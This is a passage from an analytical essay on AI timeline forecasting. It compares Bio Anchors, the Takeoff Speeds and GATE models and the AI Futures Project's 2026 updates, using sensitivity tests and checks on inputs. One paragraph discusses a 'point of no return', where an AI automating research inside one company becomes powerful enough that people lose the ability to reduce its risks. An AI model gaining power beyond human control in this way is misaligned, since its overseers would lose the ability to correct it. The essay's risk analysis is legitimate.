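The forecasts changed substantially during 2026 with no change in the spending assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 when the model came out and mid-2028 by April 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Nobody had updated the model's compute projections since December, although by August Halstead expected more capital spending on AI.

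The August version also relied less on time horizons and added two other ways of estimating what an Automated Coder requires: developers' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The authors preferred uplift, and a simple version of that method needs three estimates. Kokotajlo's were that AI currently doubled engineers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

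This calculation leaves out spending, but spending still affects the result. Engineers' gains have grown while computing budgets were roughly tripling every year, and extrapolating those gains to 2028 means assuming that whatever caused them will continue until then.

The August version also made compute more important by simulating the training run of the leading AI model. It does this because a new algorithm helps only after a developer has trained a model with it. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this change makes the later acceleration somewhat slower and makes it possible to estimate the effect of a policy that reduces developers' compute.

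In November the group's forecasts became much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising, and had guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

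All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

If these dates are right, a ceiling of 1% of GDP would come too late to affect them. OpenAI's bill would not reach that level until 2028, and the cost of the largest training run would not reach it before 2030. The METR estimate also weakens the case that algorithms improve in strict proportion to compute, since AI seems to be speeding up research more than additional chips would explain. However, the estimate is partly a guess about one company, and METR published its analysis quickly and warned that it might contain errors.

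A sudden fall in investment could matter sooner. One of the group's simple extrapolations, which assumes no further acceleration, puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in September 2027. If progress were strictly proportional to compute growth, and that growth halved in November 2026, the remaining ten months would become 20 and the date would move to July 2028. This delay is probably too long, because the calculation assumes that AI researchers could not make up for the missing chips.

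### Have the 2026 results overtaken these milestones?

No published time horizon has reached a week or a month yet, but the measurements have made Whitfill's dates look late. A working month of 167 hours is 54 times as long as the 80% horizon METR measured for the Mythos preview in May 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it did until 2025, it would reach a month in September 2029. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, it would get there in early 2028.

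OpenAI's projected slowdown begins at about that time. Developers would then reach this milestone before computing power started to grow more slowly, so most of its seven-year delay would disappear. If the horizon instead returns to its older pace of growth, part of the delay remains.

Measuring such long horizons is difficult. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take people at least eight hours, up from 14 before. Longer tasks cost more to write, and METR has to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have practically given up on measuring horizons by 2027, when it would matter whether the trend was still exponential.

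Other comparisons also show progress catching up with aggressive forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared events with AI 2027, a scenario their group had published the year before in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they expected slower growth in training compute to reduce it further. By July, their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%. In November, the group estimated that the acceleration of progress due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

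AI's research taste, the main obstacle after coding in the AI Futures Model, may be closer to human level than the group had assumed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. An AI that chooses experiments well gets more algorithmic progress from the same number of chips, so a spending ceiling would slow progress less than Whitfill's equations imply.

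## What if AI changes growth and investment before the forecast date?

The forecast date would be earlier, mainly because AI would speed up research on chips and algorithms, and much less because it would raise GDP. In the worked example, if the economy began growing by 32% a year in 2047, about five years before the baseline date, effective compute would reach the requirement only 1.5 years earlier. If hardware and algorithms improved twice as fast from 2047, it would reach the requirement 2.4 years earlier.

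### Fixed inputs and calculated ones

In Cotra's model, the forecaster sets GDP growth at 3% and the spending share at 1%, and the rest of the calculation doesn't change them. Economists call such inputs exogenous. In an endogenous model, the forecaster instead supplies rules, such as how much people save or how much progress each dollar of research produces, and the model calculates growth and investment from them.

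An endogenous model can include feedback, but it needs many more assumptions. To replace the single figure of 3%, a forecaster has to decide which tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute, how much the remaining tasks limit output, and who invests the extra income. Each of these is harder to measure than GDP growth.

### The circular definition

Assuming fixed growth also creates a circularity. Under Cotra's definition, transformative AI makes the economy double every two and a half years, or grow by 32% a year. Yet her calculation has GDP growing by 3% a year until somebody can afford the training run. Both can be true only if AI has almost no effect on growth before that date and a very large effect soon afterwards.

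Weaker AI would probably raise growth first. In the median simulation of Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, world output is doubling every 21 years a decade before AI can do all cognitive work. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years with five years to go, and to 2.4 years with two years to go. At that two-year mark, the economy would meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Davidson cautions in his report for Open Philanthropy that these growth rates are probably too high, because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

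The table shows what such feedback could do to the worked example. Each change starts in 2047.

| Change from 2047 onwards | Effect on the baseline date |
|---|---|
| GDP grows by 10% a year | 0.5 years earlier |
| GDP grows by 32% a year | 1.5 years earlier |
| Spending share rises from 1% to 3% | 1.9 years earlier |
| Hardware and algorithms improve twice as fast | 2.4 years earlier |
| Growth of 32%, a share of 3% and research twice as fast | 3.6 years earlier |

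Growth of 32% raises the spending ceiling by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, which is about what cheaper hardware already contributes. Growth that fast would have to last many years to move the date far. The circularity is therefore a flaw in the forecast's logic, but it adds little error to the baseline date.

### How the Takeoff Speeds model works

Each time step in Davidson's 2023 model begins with the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI can do. His best guess is that AI can do 20% of these tasks when effective compute is equivalent to 1e32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all of them at 1e36 FLOP.

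Partial automation then raises output. If AI does a fraction x of the tasks and has enough chips to run on, output grows by a factor between

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

The lower figure comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. When AI does half of the tasks, people have twice as much time for each of the others, so output doubles. The higher figure assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but output still rises only eightfold because the other half depends on people. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's guess about how much the remaining tasks limit output. The supply of machinery also limits growth. He guessed that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work, with no extra machinery, would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold.

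In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" to AI's value when it can do 6% of tasks. Annual growth in spending then jumps from 4% to 17% for hardware research and from 20% to 25% for software research. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and developers quickly increase the fraction of those chips used for the largest training run until it reaches a cap.

Research spending in turn improves hardware and algorithms. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. For software research, he estimated about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. But after yearly spending starts growing by 17% a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. Automation works faster, because AI that does half of the research tasks at least doubles the amount of research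 done in a year.

Finally, higher output pays for larger training runs. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. That adds only 0.017 orders of magnitude a year, compared with total growth of 0.40 in the original version, so this part of the loop has little effect until growth becomes extreme.

With Davidson's best-guess settings, going from 20% to full automation takes about 12 years if AI does none of the work and about five years if AI does some of it. The table compares the resulting dates with those of Bio Anchors.

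| Requirement with 2020 algorithms, FLOP | Bio Anchors | Takeoff Speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending, while other changes reduced the difference. The gap is wider for higher requirements partly because he paired them with a longer period of partial automation, which gives AI more time to help. In another variant, developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when they run the model. This makes the best guess about five years earlier still, which probably explains why the original date in the 2025 re-run was 2040 and not 2044.

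### Why investment rises in the model

Davidson assumed a path for investment instead of deriving it from the profits companies expect. In a description published by Open Philanthropy, he called this part of the model "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after investors recognize AI's potential. He has acknowledged that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to finance training runs much above $5 billion. In the worked example, if spending stopped rising at $5 billion, the date would move back about eight years, to 2060.

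The 6% trigger causes another problem. A critic who examined the model's code found that making full automation harder can bring the investment boom forward. If a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% automation at 1e32, the boom starts about two and a half years sooner, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed.

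This happens because the code places all the thresholds on one scale. It divides the distance between 20% and full automation into seven equal steps and puts the 5% threshold two and a half steps below the 20% one. Widening that distance from four to seven orders of magnitude also widens each step, so the requirement for 5% falls from about 4e30 to 3e29 FLOP. Davidson argued that if tasks are widely spread above 20%, they are probably widely spread below it too, which is a reasonable general expectation. But a forecaster who has learned something only about the hardest tasks shouldn't have to change the date of an investment boom set off by automating the easiest ones.

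### How GATE decides what to invest

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model from Epoch AI, calculates how much a single planner running the world economy would invest to achieve a goal. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop. Each year the planner divides output between consumption and four kinds of investment: AI chips, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides the available computation between training AI and running it.

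The planner chooses whatever gives the highest value of

the sum over all future years of e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person, n is population growth and t is the number of years from now. β, which is 5% by default, is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. η, which is 1.45, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

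A standard result in economics turns this goal into a minimum return on investment:

minimum return = β + η × growth of consumption per person

If consumption per person is growing by 20% a year, the planner invests only in projects that return at least 34% a year, because people who will soon be much richer have less reason to save. GATE lets users set η as high as 6, which would raise the minimum return to 125% a year. So η, which describes human preferences and has nothing to do with AI, can strongly affect how much the planner invests.

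### Diminishing returns and adjustment costs

In GATE, hardware gets better only if someone pays for research:

yearly growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

H is the computation per year that a dollar of hardware provides, R is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant that matches the equation to recent progress. The default for λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The default for φ is 0.0769, so each tenfold improvement slows further progress by about 16%.

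At the start, $100 billion of research a year gives a growth rate of 27.5%, equivalent to Cotra's hardware halving time of 2.5 years. But because improvements get harder to find, the research budget has to grow by about 16% a year to keep up that pace. By 2052 it would be almost $6 trillion, or about 2.4% of world output if the world economy grew by 3% a year.

Cotra's fixed halving time therefore implicitly assumes that research spending will grow fast enough to sustain it. If the research budget grew only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year, GATE's equation would give 2.7 orders of magnitude of hardware progress by 2052 instead of 3.2, and the baseline date would be almost three years later. Under Davidson's estimate of the returns to research, the assumption is much milder, because cumulative spending needs to grow only about 5% a year. The two models therefore differ on whether hardware progress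 can continue at its past rate without a huge increase in research.

GDP growth has only a small extra effect through the research budget. If that budget grows by 2% a year instead of 3%, the forecast date moves by another two months.

GATE also slows hardware progress as hardware approaches a physical limit, which by default is five orders of magnitude above the starting level. Halfway to that limit, progress is half as fast as the equation above would give.

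Rapid expansion also costs more. Chip factories take years to build and depend on specialised equipment, so the cost of new computing capacity in GATE rises steeply with the speed of construction:

cost relative to slow expansion = ((1 + s)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × s)

Here s is the capacity added during a set adjustment period, as a multiple of existing capacity. *GATE* uses values above 2 for χ. If χ is 3, doubling capacity in that period costs 2.3 times as much per chip as expanding slowly, and quadrupling it costs seven times as much. Cotra's model has no such penalty, so a developer can spend 1% of GDP on one run without raising the price of chips.

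### How large investment and growth become

Even with these costs, the planner's best AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The five technology companies with the largest AI budgets actually spent $381 billion on all capital projects that year, about one sixty-fifth as much.

The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually produce as much value as all of them, bringing full automation forward by about six months would justify spending $25 trillion, before discounting. This investment covers the entire AI industry and its research, so it is not comparable with Cotra's 1% for a single training run.

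In GATE's default run, growth rises long before full automation, and the world economy is growing by more than 20% a year by the time AI can do 30% of tasks. A rough calculation shows why. With the default settings, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would make output 1.8 times as large, even with no extra machines, because people could concentrate on the other 70%. Spread over three years, that increase is growth of about 22% a year.

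Potlogea and Ho, who helped to build the model, also tried less favourable assumptions. In one test, the planner underestimated the returns to research tenfold, to reflect that companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. This barely changed investment in 2025. When the planner also faced a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of output. When they added the assumption that workers can't move to new tasks, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

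When growth takes off depends most on the automation assumptions, especially the range of effective compute over which AI goes from doing few tasks to doing all of them. The growth from each step of automation depends on how well plentiful AI labour on some tasks can make up for scarce human labour on others. Investment then depends on this expected growth, the planner's preferences, and the costs of rapid expansion.

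### What economists object to

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of this at about one in a thousand in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025). Reading the paper hardly changed their view. Benzell, who had commented on the model before its release, pointed out that growth this fast requires output to rise by about a fifth in a single year on average across sectors, including mining and cleaning. Even if people could do a quarter of all work remotely, AI would have to take over practically all of that quarter by 2027, because there would be no time to build robots for the rest.

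They also objected that users can't make the model produce an ordinary future. With the most pessimistic settings it allowed, Benzell still got growth of 10% in 2030. When Fradkin changed the setting for how gradually automation arrives, the surge moved from 2027 to 2028. He found this sensitivity suspicious because nobody has good evidence for that setting.

Benzell objected most strongly to the planner. Countries compete, companies duplicate each other's training runs, and governments decide how much to borrow. Automation would also shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different fraction of it. He would have preferred to let users enter a saving rate directly. This seems right for forecasting, because the planner's 24% is what would be best for an imaginary household under the model's assumptions, and actual investors have not chosen anything close to it.

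The model's builders largely share the doubts about its numbers. Potlogea and Ho called growth of 23% in 2027 "extremely unlikely". They suggested several reasons why actual investment is so much lower than in the model, including regulation and uncertainty about robotics, but could not identify the main one. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE's results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It describes the quantitative predictions as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns. Some settings also cause numerical errors, so Epoch AI advises users to check any surprising result by changing the settings slightly.

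GATE is too conservative in other respects. In the model, AI raises output only by doing existing work, not by inventing better products or machines outside computing. Potlogea and Ho also found that algorithms in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000%. That rules out the kind of feedback inside AI companies that is central to the AI Futures Model. GATE is therefore useful for showing that partial automation could justify far more investment, but its dates should be given almost no weight.

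### GDP may respond late

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that the decisive developments in AI could come before GDP growth speeds up. He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow after different delays. An AI system that automates research inside one company could become extremely powerful while most factories and hospitals still work as before. Anyone who expects the two to coincide needs a reason to think the abilities and delays would match.

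Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers controlled the oceans and much of the Americas, and this would have been very hard to reverse. World economic growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying on this analogy, which is loose because conquest and software spread in very different ways. The main counterargument, which he attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that companies can develop and release AI products much faster than they could with earlier technologies, so GDP might respond in time.

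Research on earlier technologies gives Kokotajlo's view some support. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin writes that companies that adopt a new technology often spend years reorganising their work before they produce more. The cost of this reorganisation appears in statistics immediately, but the benefits appear much later.

If AI raises GDP late, that growth would contribute less to larger training runs, but AI could still speed up its own development. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because these activities don't deal directly with the public and face less regulation. Investors can also respond to AI companies' current or expected revenue without waiting for national statistics.

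Events so far fit this order. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. A year earlier, US GDP was growing by about 2%, and much of AI's contribution to that growth came from building data centres, not from using AI. There is no comparable sign of a jump in GDP growth.

### When fixed inputs are good enough

A fixed growth rate is adequate if effective compute can reach the requirement while hardware and algorithms are still improving, but it is a poor approximation for the highest requirements. Once hardware and algorithms have reached their limits, each further order of magnitude of effective compute takes 78 years at 3% growth, 24 years at 10% and about eight at 32%. A forecaster who puts a lot of weight on the evolution anchor therefore needs to consider whether weaker AI would have raised growth before those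 limits are reached.

A preset spending path is harder to defend. A rule such as "doubles every two years, up to 1% of GDP" works for a few years if it starts from current data, but it can't account for how investors would react to a breakthrough or a disappointment. Neither Davidson's trigger nor GATE's planner predicts those reactions well, so a forecaster would do better to try several spending paths than to rely on either model's output.

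The assumption that research progresses at a fixed rate is now the weakest of these simplifications. The worked example gives a date of 2036, using the measured growth rates from earlier and assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of spending. If GDP grew by 10% a year from 2027, the date would be about five months earlier. If algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude a year, were 1.7 times as fast from 2027, the date would be more than three years earlier, in late 2032.

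## How should the assumptions be tested together?

A forecaster should vary all the inputs at once, over stated ranges, and allow for the links between them. In this test of the worked example, algorithmic progress accounts for 71% of the variance in the forecast date, hardware prices for 18%, the spending share for 5% and GDP growth for 0.3%. The spread of forecast dates is almost three times as wide if hardware and algorithms speed up or slow down together as it is if faster progress in one offsets slower progress in the other.

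### Why changing one input at a time can mislead

Changing one input at a time shows how far the forecast date moves when the other inputs keep their starting values. The same change can have a very different effect if those values change. Slower spending growth delayed the baseline date by about six years, but it added 29 years once the other tournament inputs were in place, because effective compute was then growing much more slowly.

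Changing one input can also create an impossible combination. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines the "FLOP gap" as how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them, and considers gaps of one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Suppose a forecaster lowers the requirement for full automation to 1e28 FLOP but leaves the gap at eight orders of magnitude. A training run of 1e20 FLOP would then be enough for AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks. GPT-3 used a thousand times as much in 2020 and could not do that.

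### Chip factories

The baseline treats GDP growth and hardware prices as independent, but they may be linked through chip factories, whose cost has been growing about six times as fast as the economy. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* raised this problem and estimated its effect. If the fall in hardware prices depends on ever more expensive factories, and factory costs stopped rising as a share of output, the commenter calculated that prices would take about 20 years to halve instead of 3.5.

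The worked example can include this link. A leading factory cost about 0.02% of world output in 2020. Suppose once this cost reaches 0.5% of output, in about 2042, it can grow no faster than the economy, and hardware progress slows in proportion. Hardware progress then adds 0.021 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.120, and the forecast date moves from 2052 to 2058. Lowering GDP growth from 3% to 2% delays the date by another two and a half years, compared with half a year in the baseline, because slower growth now reduces hardware progress as well as spending.

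Another commenter pointed out that factories' output has risen along with their cost, and suggested that manufacturers could build smaller factories if the largest became unaffordable. The first commenter, who works in a related industry, answered that a factory that cost a fiftieth as much would produce far less than a fiftieth of the chips. The machines that print the finest patterns cost about €150 million each in 2021, and they need a laser above a certain power to work.

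How much this matters depends on how fast factory costs grow. The same commenter cited a McKinsey figure of 13% a year for 2001 to 2014, which means costs doubled about every five and a half years. At that rate, a factory wouldn't cost 0.5% of world output until about 2055, after the baseline date. The factory argument is therefore a good reason to test a link between growth and hardware, but weak evidence that hardware progress will stall by the 2040s.

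### Single values make a forecast look too certain

Barnett objected that Cotra entered hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same objection about hardware and algorithms in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Neither mentioned GDP growth, which Cotra also entered as a single number.

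Hobbhahn also changed several inputs together. In his best guess, better algorithms halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and hardware prices halve every 2.8 years. He also lowered the computation requirement and gave much less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. Together, these changes moved the median forecast from 2052 to 2036. In the worked example, his two halving times alone give a date of about 2046, so much of the shift probably came from the lower requirement and the new weights.

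He thought this forecast was still overconfident, so he used his own judgement to make a wider one, with a 10% chance by about 2028, a median of 2041 and a 75% chance by 2058. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier, so an earlier median would have improved the forecast more than the wider range did.

Cotra tested combinations of inputs. Her range of plausible medians, from 2040 to 2080, comes from complete sets of aggressive and conservative assumptions. In the aggressive set, for example, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors have a combined weight of 50% instead of 25%.

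The range from 2040 to 2080 shows where the median of the forecast might be. The range of likely arrival dates is wider. Even with her best-guess inputs, the probability of transformative AI is 10% by about 2032 and doesn't reach 75% until about 2085.

The conservative estimate is also less certain than it looks. Karnofsky wrote that the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century however it was run. Barnett replied that this was only barely true, because the conservative run had a median of 2100. Cotra presumably gave 2080 because she thinks the model's probabilities are too low for distant years.

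### Monte Carlo sampling

A Monte Carlo analysis replaces the single numbers with ranges and calculates the date for many random draws, as Epoch AI's Direct Approach model does. The forecaster can also state which inputs tend to move together. The most aggressive and most conservative cases that Hadshar tested combine extreme values, which rarely occur together in random draws. If three inputs are independent and each has a 5% chance of passing its extreme value, all three will do so in one draw out of 8,000 on average.

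Epoch AI wrote the code for the Takeoff Speeds model and ran 10,000 simulations. For most inputs, Davidson had chosen a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. For the requirement, he used Cotra's distribution raised by one order of magnitude, because automating all cognitive work is harder than transforming the economy.

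He also correlated the inputs. Spending that grows quickly in one area of AI probably grows quickly in the others, so he gave these inputs a strong correlation. He gave a lower requirement a medium correlation with faster investment and with a smaller FLOP gap. He then discarded draws which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This rule alone reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

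The table shows when the probability of full automation reaches each level. The last column uses a lower distribution for the requirement.

| Probability that AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Median requirement of about 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 |

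According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results on the model's website, 89% of the runs in the middle column reach full automation before 2100. The median is 2043, close to the date from the best-guess settings alone. The sampling adds a range of dates, from 2029 to at least 2100 for the middle 80% of runs. Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude makes the median almost ten years earlier, or about two years for each order of magnitude. This is half the effect in the baseline example, because effective compute grows faster in Davidson's model.

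These percentiles still depend on Davidson's judgement. He thought he had probably made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. But most inputs could not fall outside the range he had chosen, which understates them.

### Which inputs matter most?

Davidson also published a ranking of the inputs. He moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value, held the rest fixed and compared the results. The most important were, in order:

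1. the training requirement
2. the FLOP gap
3. how much research speeds up when the number of researchers doubles
4. how much software improves for a given amount of research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far extra computation while running a model can make up for a smaller training run

GDP growth and a ceiling on spending are not among them. But this ranking is for takeoff speed, the time between 20% and full automation, not the arrival date. The same change can move these two results in opposite directions. If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider FLOP gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because useful AI arrives earlier and helps with research for longer.

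Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". The sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, so it ignores the correlations between inputs that the Monte Carlo analysis includes. An input's rank also depends on how wide a range Davidson gave it.

Variance-based measures deal with the first problem. Variance is the average squared distance of the dates from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in years. The "first-order" measure for an input is the fraction of the variance that a forecaster could expect to remove by learning that input's true value:

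first-order share of input X = variance of the average date for each value of X ÷ total variance

If the inputs are independent, these shares add up to at most 100%. Any remainder comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

### A worked test with four inputs

The worked example is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose that each of four inputs has two possible values and that a coin toss decides between them:

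- GDP grows by 4% or 2% a year. The lower rate is the recent US trend, and the higher is close to the pace of the world economy, which had a doubling time of 19 years in 2019 according to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*.
- The spending share is 1% or 0.1%.
- Hardware prices halve every 2 or every 3.5 years.
- The computation that algorithms need halves every 16 months, as in the study of image classifiers, or every 3.5 years, the slowest rate Cotra used.

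With the baseline requirement and no limit on algorithms, the 16 combinations of assumptions give dates from 2042 to 2068. The mean is close to the baseline date, and the standard deviation is 8.2 years. For each assumption, the difference column compares the average date of the eight combinations that use one value with the average date of the eight that use the other.

| Input | Average difference in the date | Part of the variance | Part of the variance if algorithms may improve threefold a year |
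|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.9 years | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Spending share | 3.8 years | 5% | 1% |
| Hardware halving time | 7.0 years | 18% | 6% |
| Algorithmic halving time | 13.8 years | 71% | 88% |
| Interactions | – | 5% | 5% |

An input's share of the variance is the square of half the difference, divided by the total variance. For algorithms, half the difference is 6.9 years and its square is 47.6, which is 71% of the total of 66.6. GDP growth has about a fifteenth of the effect of algorithms on the date, so after squaring it contributes less than a two-hundredth as much to the variance.

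The assumptions interact in small but clear ways. A spending share of 0.1% instead of 1% delays the forecast date by about two and a half years when hardware and algorithms both improve quickly, and by more than five years when both improve slowly.

The last column replaces the 16-month halving time with threefold yearly progress, which is close to the measured rate. Algorithmic progress then accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance. In half of these combinations, effective compute reaches the requirement by 2038, so the other inputs have little time to affect the date.

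*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input, and these results support that suggestion. Cotra's report contained both the 16-month and the 3.5-year figures. A test like this one would have shown that the input she had researched least mattered more than hardware and spending combined. The test would not have corrected the forecast, however, because even the earliest of the 16 dates is 2042.

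The test so far assumes that the four inputs are independent. If hardware and algorithms are always both fast or both slow, the standard deviation rises from 8.2 to 10.6 years. If one is always fast when the other is slow, the standard deviation falls to 3.9 years. Barnett gave a reason to expect the first pattern. Slow hardware progress would leave researchers with less computing power to test new algorithms, although it would also put more pressure on them to find better ones. For most forecasters, learning how hardware and algorithmic progress are related would narrow the range of dates more than a better estimate of GDP growth would.

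The test also gives a rough idea of how overconfident Cotra's forecast was. The medians of her anchors, with her weights, have a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, or 12.3 years at the baseline's rate. Independent uncertainties add as squares, so including the four inputs gives

√(12.3² + 8.2²) = 14.8 years

which is about a fifth wider. The increase would be smaller still if the calculation included the spread within each anchor. Barnett and Hobbhahn were right that the published distribution was too narrow, but single values for the other inputs were a smaller problem than the wrong value for algorithms.

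### Checks for any compute-based forecast

A reader can find many problems without running a simulation. These five checks need only the forecast's stated inputs and a calculator.

1. Convert the spending share into dollars. Davidson's model lets the cost of the largest training run rise to about 1% of GDP, which sounds the same as Cotra's limit. But he meant world GDP, about $100 trillion, so his limit is about $1 trillion. That is more than three times 1% of US GDP.

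2. Separate one training run from a company's total spending. OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 is about 0.16% of US GDP, while its largest run probably costs about 0.01%. Using the smaller figure as the ceiling instead of the larger one would delay the baseline date by almost five years.

3. Ask who pays, and for how long. If a developer carried out one run at the baseline's ceiling in every year from 2042 to 2052, the runs alone would cost about $5 trillion. A company, a government and a group of investors would each have different reasons to stop before then.

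4. Check whether spending reaches the ceiling before effective compute reaches the requirement. With every quantity in orders of magnitude, compare

   years to the ceiling = gap between spending and the ceiling ÷ (spending growth − GDP growth)

   years to the requirement = gap between effective compute and the requirement ÷ (hardware + algorithms + spending growth)

In the baseline these are 17.3 and 23.5 years, so the ceiling affects the date. With threefold algorithmic progress the second figure drops to 12.3 years, below the first, and the ceiling no longer affects the date.

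5. Look for inputs that contradict each other. Examples are a low requirement with slow growth in spending, steady hardware progress with a research budget that never grows, and a growth rate for the world economy with a ceiling based on US GDP. A forecaster also shouldn't add an AI boom to a growth rate that already includes one.
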